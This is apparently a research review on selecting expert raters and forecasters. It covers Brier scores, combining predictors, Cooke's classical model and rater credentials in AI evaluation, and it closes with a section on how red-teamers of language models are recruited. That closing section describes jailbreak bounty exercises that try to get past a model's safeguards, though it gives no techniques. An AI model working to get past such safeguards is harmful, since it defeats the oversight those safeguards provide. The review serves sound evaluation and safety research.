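Comparing predictors across studies is difficult because the people, the tasks and the measures of success all change at once. Forecasting tournaments offer a cleaner comparison. Hundreds of people estimate the probability of events such as a president's leaving office by a given date, and the organisers score them when the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores

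$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Since forecasters choose which questions to answer, researchers usually compare each score with other people's scores on the same question.

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of it from 16 papers. They sorted the signs into five classes: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour during a tournament, psychological traits such as reasoning ability, and expertise. They then compared many of the signs using data from 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran for four seasons from 2011. The table gives the size of the correlations with accuracy.

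| Sign | Published studies | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.18 to 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Closeness to other people's forecasts | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Frequency of updating forecasts | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning and number tests | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Citation record (h-index) | 0.00 to 0.15 | – |
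| Self-rated expertise | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Past accuracy predicts performance much better than anything on a CV. In one study of clinical trials, doctors who had worked on a trial were, if anything, slightly worse than outsiders at predicting whether the treatment would work. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were reliable, with a correlation of 0.97 between one half of their questions and the other, but had no relation to their accuracy.

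Some of these contrasts would be smaller in other settings. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, covers the first two years of the same tournament, when entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds of the forecasters had some postgraduate training, and on a short reasoning test the forecasters scored about as well as MIT students. The correlation of 0.01 therefore compares highly educated people with slightly more educated ones, and both groups might well outperform the general public. Forecasters could also look things up, which probably made prior knowledge less valuable than it would be to someone judging an answer from memory.

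The 0.74 also overstates how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein split each person's questions at random, so both halves came from the same period, when the forecaster had the same amount of free time and interest. From one season to the next, the correlation between people's rankings was only 0.37 to 0.44. That is still higher than for any of the tests or CV facts in the table, but an accuracy record evidently becomes less predictive over time.

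### How many questions make a track record?

If all questions are equally informative, the reliability of a score based on n of them is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on any two single questions. Each half in the Good Judgment Project data had about 21 questions per person, and a reliability of 0.74 at that length means that ρ is about 0.12. One question therefore reveals very little about a forecaster. Five give a reliability of about 0.40, ten about 0.58, and forty about 0.85.

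If the workshop questions were about as informative as these, the pooled correlation of 0.19 between reputation and accuracy would have been 0.25 to 0.30 with a perfectly reliable test. This estimate is rough because factual questions in biology may behave differently from political forecasts, but it suggests that five questions are far too few to sort good evaluators from bad ones.

Even a small number of questions can help identify better forecasters. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered 15 of them on average. The two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on the remaining questions over the rest of the two years.

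Until forecasters have a track record, an organiser has to rely on other signs, which Atanasov and Himmelstein expect to lose value as results come in. This happened in a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In its first season, tests and background facts accounted for about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Past performance became more informative than the tests once about 20 questions had resolved. After 80 questions, a model that combined the tests, background facts and past performance accounted for 57% of the differences in accuracy on later questions. The early records were useful partly because they reflected how much effort forecasters were making. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. In the second season, when forecasters were paid and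 had to make a set number of forecasts, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

### The arithmetic of combining two measures

An organiser with two weak signs might hope that together they make a strong one. Whether they do depends on how much the signs overlap. Suppose two measures correlate with performance at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₁₂. If we weight them as well as possible, the correlation R between the combined score and performance is given by

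$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

The first two terms in the numerator add up what each measure contributes alone, and the third subtracts what they share so it isn't counted twice.

If two measures each correlate with performance at 0.3 and are uncorrelated with each other, combining them raises the correlation to 0.42 (R² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18). Four such measures would raise it to 0.6.

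Now suppose the same two measures correlate with each other at 0.7:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.18 - 2(0.3)(0.3)(0.7)}{1-0.49} = \frac{0.054}{0.51} \approx 0.106$$

R is only about 0.33, so the second measure adds almost nothing. More measures of the same kind wouldn't help much either. If they all correlate at 0.7 with one another, R can't exceed 0.36, however many are combined.

The third case is closer to a real choice. A work sample correlates with performance at 0.5, and the organiser considers adding a self-rating at 0.29, the average from Zell and Krizan. Self-ratings usually correlate with tests at about that level, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the overlap:

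$$R^2 = \frac{0.25 + 0.084 - 2(0.5)(0.29)(0.3)}{1-0.09} = \frac{0.247}{0.91} \approx 0.27$$

Adding a self-rating to the work sample raises R from 0.50 to 0.52. The chance that someone above the median on the predictor is also above the median in performance rises from 66.7% with the work sample alone to 67.4% with the combined score. The extra question takes almost no time, so there's no harm in asking it, but it will rarely change who gets the job. If the self-rating and the work sample correlated at 0.58 instead of 0.3, the self-rating would add nothing, because the work sample would already capture everything useful in it.

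Combining measures helps most when their errors have different causes. A reasoning test might underrate someone who is slow with puzzles, and a knowledge test might underrate someone who has just changed fields. Few people will be underrated on both, so combining the scores partly cancels the errors. But if a polished CV leads both a candidate and their colleagues to overrate the candidate's skill, averaging their ratings won't correct the error. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85. If each correlated with accuracy at 0.20, combining them would raise that correlation to only 0.21.

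Mellers and colleagues gave forecasters two political knowledge tests a year apart. The tests correlated with accuracy at 0.18 and 0.20 and with each other at 0.59, so by the formula, combining them gives a correlation with accuracy of 0.21. A spatial reasoning test correlated with accuracy at 0.23 but with the second knowledge test at only 0.08, and combining those two gives 0.29. The reasoning test was only slightly better on its own than the first knowledge test, but adding it to the second knowledge test raised the correlation by more than six times as much as adding the first did.

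### What larger combinations achieved

Mellers and colleagues found that reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with forecasting accuracy. Two measures of behaviour during the tournament, how often people updated their forecasts and how long they deliberated, had a combined correlation of 0.54. Using both sets of measures, along with whether the organisers had assigned people to training and to teams, raised the correlation to 0.64.

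The higher figures need some discounting. Mellers and colleagues fitted the weights to the same people whose accuracy they were predicting, and they note that the correlations would be smaller in fresh data. Updating can also improve accuracy in itself, because later forecasts can use more recent news. When they analysed only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. Updating is therefore a doubtful predictor of performance on tasks with a single attempt, such as marking an answer right or wrong.

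Atanasov and Himmelstein used a stricter method, which gives a measure no weight unless it improves the prediction by more than a set penalty. Before any outcomes were known, the method gave weight to closeness to other people's forecasts, boldness of first forecasts and updating habits, and very little to reasoning tests. It gave no weight to knowledge tests, advanced degrees, open-mindedness or self-rated expertise. Once past accuracy was available, it gave no weight to reasoning tests either.

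Boldness correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, so an organiser who looked at the correlations one at a time would probably have dropped it. Yet it received the second-largest weight in the model without accuracy data. This may be because boldness helps to distinguish people who stay close to the crowd because they know a lot from those who do so because they are timid.

Hiring research has found similar results for combined measures. Sackett and colleagues took five methods (ability tests, structured interviews, integrity tests, a personality measure and background questionnaires) and calculated how well every possible combination would predict performance. The average correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best single method in their review. Under the earlier, higher estimates for the individual methods, the average had been 0.51, so combining methods made up much of the loss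 from the revision.

### Hoffman's five classes of method

The formula requires correlations that most projects don't have. A team hiring six specialists in an unusual field can't estimate how well each sign predicts performance, so it needs a rule of thumb. Hoffman (2023) offers one in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, mainly to replace the popular idea that ten years or 10,000 hours of practice make an expert. That idea came from studies of chess and of famous musicians, and ten years was only an average, with large differences between people. Hoffman adds that someone can become competent and then stay at that level for the rest of a career.

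Hoffman sorts the ways of identifying experts into five classes:

- Detailed career interviews, which estimate the hours a person has spent on the task itself, as opposed to hours at work.
- Professional standards and achievements, such as licences.
- Measured performance on familiar tasks, preferably more than one.
- Analysis of who goes to whom for help with which problems.
- Methods for drawing out a person's knowledge and strategies, for instance by having them map the concepts of their field and how these connect.

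The rule is to use methods from at least two of the classes, and ideally three. Hoffman also objects to dividing people into experts and novices, and prefers a scale borrowed from the medieval craft guilds that runs from novice through apprentice, journeyman and expert to master.

Studies of weather forecasters are Hoffman's main example. Researchers used career records to estimate how long each person had spent actually forecasting. Weather offices already kept "skill scores", which measure how much a forecast improves on predicting the usual weather for the place and season. The forecasters also drew maps of their knowledge, which an experienced colleague checked statement by statement. Those identified as experts had worked in more varied climates, some for well over 10,000 hours, and colleagues consulted them on particular problems such as hurricane tracks. They were right 85% of the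 time about summer thunderstorms, which are especially hard to predict.

The measures agree well here, but agreement is easier to get in weather forecasting than in almost any other field, because forecasters get quick, clear feedback. Hoffman acknowledges that nobody has yet collected cases in which the approach failed. A project could also follow the rule and learn very little. Career interviews, licences and reputation come from three different classes, but in Burgman and colleagues' workshops reputation largely followed experience, and neither was a good guide to accuracy. It would be safer to require measured performance as one of the methods and to choose others that have as little in common with it as possible.

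Sometimes measuring performance isn't practical. Hoffman describes a project to record what senior staff at American electric utilities knew before many of them retired. Designing tests for dozens of specialised jobs would have taken too long, so managers named the people everyone went to, such as "the turbine guy". This was reasonable for that purpose because colleagues had seen these people repair the same machines for years and knew whether the machines worked afterwards, which is far better evidence than a one-minute introduction.

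### Cooke's classical model

Some risk analysts use test results to decide how much each expert's opinion should count. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. It is meant for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how often a new type of valve will fail. The analyst mixes these with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

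The seed questions produce two scores. The first, calibration, measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match what happened. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall outside their 90% ranges about one time in ten. On ten seed questions, such an expert would miss five or more only about once in 600 times, so five misses is strong evidence of overconfidence. Cooke's version also checks how the true answers fall on either side of the expert's middle value, and the score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The second score, information, is higher when the ranges are narrower. Without it, an expert could score perfectly by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

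An expert with calibration C and information I then gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the analyst divides each weight by the total. The cut-off α is the value at which the weighted panel does best on the seed questions. Calibration can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information usually differs much less, so calibration decides most of the weighting. One or two people often end up with nearly all of it.

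Critics have concentrated on how the weights are tested, because using the same seed questions that set them is bound to make the weighted panel look good. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008, and when he tested the weights on questions left out of the calculation, he found no consistent advantage over giving every expert the same weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke later analysed 33 studies, repeatedly setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted panel beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, which would be very unlikely by chance. However, Colson and Cooke scored each panel by multiplying its calibration by its information, and the weighted panels won because they were more precise, even though they were somewhat worse calibrated. Whether that makes them better depends on what the estimates are for, and someone setting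 a safety limit might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

The other difficulty is that skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the real ones. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people who were overconfident on a political quiz were slightly worse forecasters, with correlations of only 0.14 and 0.15 in the two seasons. In the Good Judgment Project, the number of right answers on such quizzes predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as calibration did. These quizzes didn't use Cooke's ranges, so they aren't a direct test of the classical model. But they predicted forecasting accuracy far less well than other forecasting questions did, so there is good reason to make seed questions as similar as possible to the real task.

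Burgman and colleagues support testing and weighting experts in principle. They advise that the people who need the experts' answers should set the seed questions, which should cover the kinds of question the experts will face. The answers to the seed questions can come from results about to be published, past cases, or data collected elsewhere. They also worried that experts might refuse to be tested, but only one of the 124 people in their workshops refused.

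## How well do raters' qualifications predict the quality of their ratings?

Qualifications predict the quality of ratings best when they reflect a large difference in training, such as the one between professional translators and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They are a poor way to choose among people with similar backgrounds, and on paid platforms some people list skills they don't have. Most AI papers don't mention testing raters' skills.

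### What papers report about their raters

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* reviewed 284 papers from the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts such as summaries, stories or dialogues. It checked each paper for 20 details that other researchers would need to understand and repeat the evaluation, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. More than half the papers reported seven or fewer of these details.

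Of the papers, 29% had no information about who the raters were, and 65% left out which platform they came from. Among the papers that gave some information, half used "domain experts", 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Education was the most commonly reported characteristic, at 48%, followed by language at 27%. The researchers recorded the label "domain expert" without checking what it was based on, so readers have to take the raters' expertise on trust in roughly a third of all the papers.

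Only 22% of the papers described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings. Those procedures include training raters as well as testing them beforehand, so probably no more than a fifth of the papers reported a test. More papers (46%) reported agreement between raters, but raters can agree and still be wrong. Most papers also had very few raters (the median was three), so one weak rater could affect many verdicts.

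These gaps matter more as developers use human ratings to check AI judges. At one large conference, 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025 had both people and an AI judge rate the same qualities. The researchers saw no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers.

The researchers did test their own coders. Three of the five coders trained for three weeks and then coded five papers that the two lead researchers had also coded. On yes-or-no questions, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The percentages above therefore contain some error, but the test gives readers an idea of how much, which a list of the coders' degrees would not have done.

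### Publications and agreement

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes its raters far more fully than most papers do. It aims to find "misinformed" comments in peer reviews of AI research, meaning criticisms that rest on a false premise and questions that the reviewed paper already answers. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours rating comments on 40 papers. They worked in five groups of three, and each group chose eight papers close to its members' research. Their ratings were the reference answers for a test of eight language models.

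For each student, Ryu and colleagues report the number of AI publications and an average score, from 1 to 5, for how closely the papers matched the student's research. The students averaged 3.93 publications and a relevance score of 4.06, which Ryu and colleagues take as signs of highly experienced and relevant experts. They also report the agreement within each group as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

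| Group | Average publications | Average relevance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.38 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 4.04 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.92 | 0.25 |

Group 3 had the fewest publications, and one of its members had none, but it had the second-highest agreement. Across the five groups, the correlation with agreement is about 0.20 for publications and about 0.72 for relevance. Five groups are too few to conclude much from either correlation, and leaving out group 2 lowers the one for relevance to about 0.43. The groups also rated different papers, so group 5 may have had harder ones.

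Ryu and colleagues read the disagreements and traced most of them to students whose research was furthest from the papers, especially two with relevance scores of 3.50 and 3.13. Familiarity with a paper's exact topic plausibly helps more than a long list of publications on other topics. But these figures measure only agreement, and nobody had independent answers to check the ratings against.

### People recruited as programmers

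Programming skill is easier to check. In *Do you really code?*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) wrote 16 short questions to keep non-programmers out of online studies meant for programmers. They tested the questions on 50 people they knew could program (17 computer science students and 33 professionals) and 100 people who mostly could not. Then they gave them to 52 workers on Clickworker, a platform for small paid tasks, who had listed programming as a skill in their profiles.

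Of those 52 workers, 42% got fewer answers right than the weakest of the 50 known programmers. With a sample this small, the true share on the platform could plausibly be from 30% to 56%. Seven of the workers chose "I don't program" when later asked their level. The known programmers had several years of experience on average, so some of those who scored below them may have been beginners.

In an earlier survey about security warnings, some of the same researchers recruited 129 people through Qualtrics, a survey company, all of whom said they could program. The researchers showed them a few lines of code that printed "hello world" backwards and asked what the output would be. Only 33 people (26%) got it right, compared with 94% of the known programmers in the later study. Most of the survey consisted of multiple-choice questions about opinions, so nothing else in the data would have revealed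 the problem. AI raters who choose the better of two answers leave equally little evidence of whether they understood the answers.

Danilova and colleagues also tested whether people could cheat. They recruited 47 more Clickworkers who hadn't listed programming, asked them to pretend to be programmers, and paid them €2 for each correct answer to eight of the questions. The table shows the share of each group that answered correctly.

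| Question | Known programmers | Non-programmers | Workers who listed programming | Non-programmers paid to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website helps you most when programming? | 100% | 6% | 58% | 62% |
| What does a compiler do? | 100% | 33% | 79% | 77% |
| What is a recursive function? | 100% | 30% | 79% | 77% |
| What is the parameter of this function? | 100% | 13% | 63% | 28% |
| What does this code return? | 94% | 7% | 46% | 26% |

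The workers who listed programming did hardly any better on the definition questions than non-programmers who were paid to pass and so had a reason to look up the answers. The workers did clearly better on the two questions that required reading code, so many of them probably could program. The people recruited through Qualtrics did no better on the "hello world" question than the non-programmers paid to pass. The conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that none of the Qualtrics recruits could program, but their claim to be programmers was very weak evidence that they could.

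Some questions failed to catch impostors. The researchers had made up a list of obscure programming languages, expecting impostors to claim a few, but only seven of the 47 impostors did. They recommended six of their 16 questions. Time limits made some of the others harder to cheat on. A 30-second limit for defining a recursive function reduced the number of paid impostors who passed from 36 to eight, though it would also have excluded four of the 50 real programmers.

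### Why people claim skills they don't have

Participants have an obvious financial reason to claim skills they lack. Clickworker and Qualtrics charge more for participants with programming skill, and those participants earn more. Researchers usually pay participants regardless of how well they perform. Someone who falsely claims a skill therefore gets access to better-paid work and, unless there is a test, has little to lose.

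Still, people who falsely claim a skill may believe they have it. Danilova and colleagues note that people who use Excel, write simple web pages or manage a website's content may sincerely consider themselves programmers. The researchers hadn't offered especially high pay to the 52 Clickworkers, so those workers had little to gain from deceiving them in particular. Vague terms cause the same problem in AI evaluation. If a recruitment form asks for "experience in medicine", a surgeon and a hospital receptionist could both truthfully tick the box.

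Screening can remove a large share of a sample. Danilova and colleagues describe a survey of app developers in which the organisers discarded 232 of 460 responses because the respondents didn't meet requirements such as answering knowledge and attention questions correctly.

Tests are worse at catching false degrees than false skills. Many people without a biology degree could pass a short biology quiz, and a few people with one would fail, so a quiz score is weak evidence of whether someone has the degree. Organisers who need the degree itself, perhaps because a regulator requires it, have to check documents. If they only need someone who can judge answers about biology, they can test that directly, and whether the degree is real matters less.

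AI has made screening harder. Danilova and colleagues ran their study before chatbots could answer programming questions, so their impostors had to search the web. A current chatbot can answer all the questions in seconds, including the ones about reading code, so a time limit no longer does much to stop impostors.

Raters could also secretly use a chatbot to produce their ratings. This would be especially damaging when the ratings are meant to check an AI judge. If some of the "human" verdicts come from a language model, the check partly compares one model with another, and the AI judge will appear to agree with humans more than it does. Even excellent credentials wouldn't reveal this, because the person who holds them may not be doing the rating.

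### Self-assessment as a way to choose raters

One way to deal with unreliable claims is to select people partly by how accurately they assess themselves. Gadiraju (2017) describes such a method for crowd workers in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*. The research behind it found that workers often don't know how competent they are and take on tasks that are too hard for them, even though they want to keep a good reputation.

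Compared with selecting workers by performance alone, Gadiraju's method improved accuracy by over 15% in judging whether a text was positive or negative, and by nearly 6% in checking images. These gains look large next to the tiny benefit of adding an ordinary self-rating to a work sample, but the method uses different information. It measures the gap between a worker's self-rating and test result, so if two workers get the same modest score, the one with the lower self-rating ranks higher.

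This might work because screening tests are short and their scores depend partly on luck. Someone who guessed several answers correctly can get the same score as someone who knew them, but the second person is more likely to predict that score. People who know their limits may also skip tasks they can't do, or take more care over them. To use this method, organisers still have to make a test with known answers. The tasks were also much simpler than judging a long answer from a modern language model, so the gains may not carry over.

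### Judging raters by how they behave

In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) judged whether raters were experts by what they did. The task was redaction, which means blacking out private information in a document. The researchers recruited 85 Americans aged 25 to 65 with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After a short tutorial, each person redacted passages of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents, such as medical notes, contracts and bank forms.

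Some of the passages were already partly redacted when participants first saw them, and these starting redactions ranged from mostly right to mostly wrong. Participants could add or remove redactions. Brynjólfsson and colleagues reasoned that an expert should do equally well from any starting point. They scored each passage against their own reference labels before and after the participant worked on it. Across 831 passages, the starting and final scores had a rank correlation (a correlation between positions in a ranking) of 0.158. The researchers concluded that their participants were not experts.

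The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Squaring 0.158 gives 0.025, so the starting scores account for only about 2.5% of the variation in the ranked final scores. The effect also describes the group as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of the 85 people were easily swayed. The study had no comparison group of professional redactors, so we can't tell whether professionals would have ignored the starting redactions. They may well have been influenced too, because it's reasonable to leave a redaction in place when somebody seems to have had a reason for it.

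Consistent results aren't enough to show expertise either. Someone who removed every redaction would produce the same result each time, and it would be useless. The participants here did much better. They redacted 89.4% of the items that the reference labels marked as always private and left 94.1% of the safe text alone. They split almost evenly over items whose sensitivity depends on context, but those items have no single right answer, so disagreement about them needs separate treatment.

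Even so, the test provides information that a degree doesn't. All 85 participants met the educational requirement, and a typical paper would have reported only that they were graduates. Because Brynjólfsson and colleagues checked for an effect of the starting redactions, they knew to calculate the human baseline only from passages that began with none. Similarly, people evaluating AI systems often see a model's suggested label or another person's verdict before giving their own. An organiser could vary the suggestion at random and measure how far the ratings follow it.

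A good score in this study also can't rule out hidden use of AI. The participants' majority decisions scored 0.77 out of 1 on average, and four leading language models scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on the same documents, so someone who secretly let a model do the work would probably have looked like a good participant. Records of how people worked are better evidence here than their scores. Brynjólfsson and colleagues recorded when each edit was made, reviewed every participant's edits by hand, and replaced four people who hadn't made an honest attempt.

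### Where credentials do separate good raters from poor ones

The best evidence for credentials comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations from a 2020 competition between machine translation systems. They used ten translations of each text, most by machines and the rest by people. The English-to-German texts had 1,418 segments, most about a sentence long, and the Chinese-to-English texts had 2,000.

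Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same translations on the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A separate group of professionals used a more detailed method. They marked each error in a segment and classed it as major or minor, and the researchers then added up the penalties:

$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

A minor punctuation error carried a penalty of 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse carried 25. Freitag and colleagues judged the other ratings against these penalties. The table gives the rank correlation between each set of ratings and the penalties, calculated from the published average scores for each version. A value of 1 means the ratings put the versions in exactly the same order as the penalties.

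| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, 0–6 scale | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Original competition ratings | 0.43 | -0.05 |

For Chinese to English, the results depended heavily on the choice of raters. The professionals rated both human translations above every machine, by 0.34 points on average. The crowd workers saw a gap of only 0.05 points, ranked a machine first and put one of the human translations seventh. For English to German, the crowd workers got the order nearly right, but placed one human translation behind two machines that the professionals thought were clearly worse.

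The comparison isn't entirely fair to the crowd workers. Each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, so the crowd's averages were noisier. This could explain some of the crowd's difficulty in ranking the machines, whose scores were very close. It probably doesn't explain why the crowd saw almost no difference between people and machines, because random errors mostly cancel out over 2,000 segments.

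A more serious concern is that professional translators also set the standard. Translators have similar training and may share preferences that ordinary readers don't, so some of the agreement between the two groups of translators could come from shared taste. But they were different people using different methods, and neither group knew which translations were by humans. Shared taste alone is unlikely to have produced almost identical rankings in both language pairs.

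The original competition ratings suggest that raters' credentials can't make up for a poor study design. For English to German, the raters were a mix of researchers and translators, who were presumably better qualified than the crowd workers, yet their ranking was much further from the standard than the crowd workers' ranking. They had rated fewer than half of the segments on average, and different documents for different systems, so a system could do well by getting easier texts.

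### When the difference in training matters

Research on translation suggests that projects can manage without specialists more easily when the systems they evaluate are weak. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation (2020)* points out that the studies supporting crowd workers used older, weaker translation systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. Any fluent reader can see that a translation full of obvious mistakes is bad, but as systems improve, the remaining mistakes take more knowledge to find. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers were more willing than professionals to accept subtle errors.

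The same should be true of other kinds of AI output. A few years ago, almost anyone could tell that a chatbot's legal advice was nonsense. If the advice is now fluent and mostly right, perhaps only a lawyer who works in that field would notice the one clause that would lose the case. So a type of rater who did well on an older model may not be good enough for a newer one, and evidence from older models can overstate how good cheap raters are.

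The choice of raters can also affect how good an AI judge appears. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 11 language models could reproduce human judgements from 20 datasets. When the judgements were on a graded scale, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features such as fluency, while experts apply stricter standards.

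Another possible explanation is that the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, and the experts may have had harder tasks. On one set of conversations that both experts and crowd workers labeled for safety, the models' agreement with either group was close to zero or negative. The models are also old. Still, a developer who checks an AI judge only against crowd workers can't assume that it would agree equally well with specialists.

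All of this evidence in favour of credentials compares groups with very different training. It doesn't show that the translator with the best credentials in a group of professionals is the best rater, and research on programmers suggests that differences in experience stop mattering quite early. In a study that Danilova and colleagues cite, 65 professional developers spent two days on 19 programming tasks. The correlation between experience and skill was strongest in the first year of experience and disappeared after about four years. On that evidence, an organiser who needs raters for computer code has little reason to prefer someone with fifteen years of experience to someone with five.

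## What is known about the skill of red-teamers?

Red-teamers differ widely in how much they find, but there is very little evidence on how to predict who will find the most. Language model red-teaming is only a few years old, and Feffer and colleagues note that it generally lacks structure. Organisers have mostly had to choose people by what they say about themselves.

### How reports describe red-teamers

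Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 used people. Their appendix lists only 15 of those 38 by the participants' expertise. Nine used experts in a subject such as healthcare, four used expert red-teamers (one exercise counts as both), two used crowd workers and one used the general public.

The labels are also imprecise. The list puts a 2025 exercise by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, under subject experts. The exercise covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its application form included questions about experience of attacking AI systems, and the people invited included newcomers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls the almost 2,000 participants in a public competition "expert red-teamers". Some of them surely were, but entering the competition doesn't show that they all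 were.

Few red-teamers have many years of experience, so it is hard to use experience as a guide to their skill. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including engineers, product managers, university researchers and a specialist in crisis management. Their average age was 26. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, and nobody for more than four. Among programmers, experience seems to matter most in the first year, so the difference between six months and three years could be informative for red-teamers too, though this is a guess based on another occupation.

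Two people who report the same experience may also have done different work. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of test prompts. Some treated red-teaming as open exploration and others as a classification problem, depending on their discipline. Someone who has spent a year sorting prompts into categories of harm may be no better than a beginner at finding new faults.

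### Anthropic's 2025 recruitment

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they chose red-teamers. Anthropic used HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to report flaws, to test whether outsiders could get past new safeguards on one of its models. It offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions it was supposed to refuse.

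About 800 people applied and the organisers invited 405, nearly all of them through a public application form. Applicants placed themselves in one of three categories: "new and looking to get started", part-time or hobbyist, and full-time bug-bounty hunter (someone who makes a living from rewards for reporting flaws). They also answered open-ended questions, which a language model, Claude 3 Opus, graded from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. The organisers admitted the highest scorers.

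The experience categories measure how much of their time people say they spend on this kind of work, not how successful they are at it. A full-time bug-bounty hunter has presumably found enough flaws to earn a living, which is evidence of ability, but those flaws may have been in ordinary software. A hobbyist could have spent more hours on language models.

The grades measure how well people write about themselves. They are still of some use, since someone who knows the work can probably describe it in more convincing detail. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly found that developers' time estimates for a small task reflected their skill. But a good writer with little ability could also get a high skill grade, and so could anyone who asked a chatbot for help. The effort grade is based on what people say before they have started, and the ethics grade depends on whether they know what an ethical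 person would say. Sharma and colleagues mention no human check on the grades in their account of the recruitment.

The exercise produced the kind of data that could have tested all this. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people were active, meaning they sent the system at least 15 queries and were blocked by the safeguards at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 counted. A language model compared each answer with the answers of a model that had no safeguards. No report had at least half as much detail as those answers on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required a similar level of detail, the most successful person answered six questions across all their reports.

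Sharma and colleagues report how the people they invited were distributed across experience categories and application scores, and separately how success was distributed among the red-teamers. They don't compare the two in their account of the recruitment and results, so readers can't tell whether full-time hunters did better than newcomers, or whether people who scored 5 for skill did better than those who scored 4.

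Comparing the 183 people's application scores with their success would have been worthwhile. If the correlation had been 0.29, the plausible range for the true correlation would have been about 0.15 to 0.42, which is narrow enough to be useful. However, the organisers admitted only applicants with high scores, which would have made the correlation smaller. To find out how well the scores separate good applicants from bad ones, they would have had to admit some low scorers too.

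The organisers measured effort directly, from the system's usage logs. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (range 3,242 to 7,417), or roughly 26 hours per active person. They calibrated this estimate against hours self-reported by 69 participants, and warn that those reports may be too high. They could have used the same logs to check whether people with high grades for effort worked longer.

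Fewer than half of the 405 people invited became active, so a report that gave only the number invited would make the exercise look more than twice as large as it was.

### How much individuals differ

The first large study to estimate the ability of individual red-teamers came from the same company. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 American crowd workers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to produce harmful answers. Around 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts, but the number of attempts does not measure skill. Workers on the main platform earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some produced many near-identical attempts.

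To separate ability from output, Ganguli and colleagues automatically scored how harmful the chatbot's worst answer was in each conversation, then fitted a statistical model to estimate each worker's effect on that score. Some workers were clearly more effective than average, and others clearly less. The comparison was fairer than most because the researchers assigned workers to chatbots at random without telling them which one they faced, so workers couldn't improve their results by choosing an easy target.

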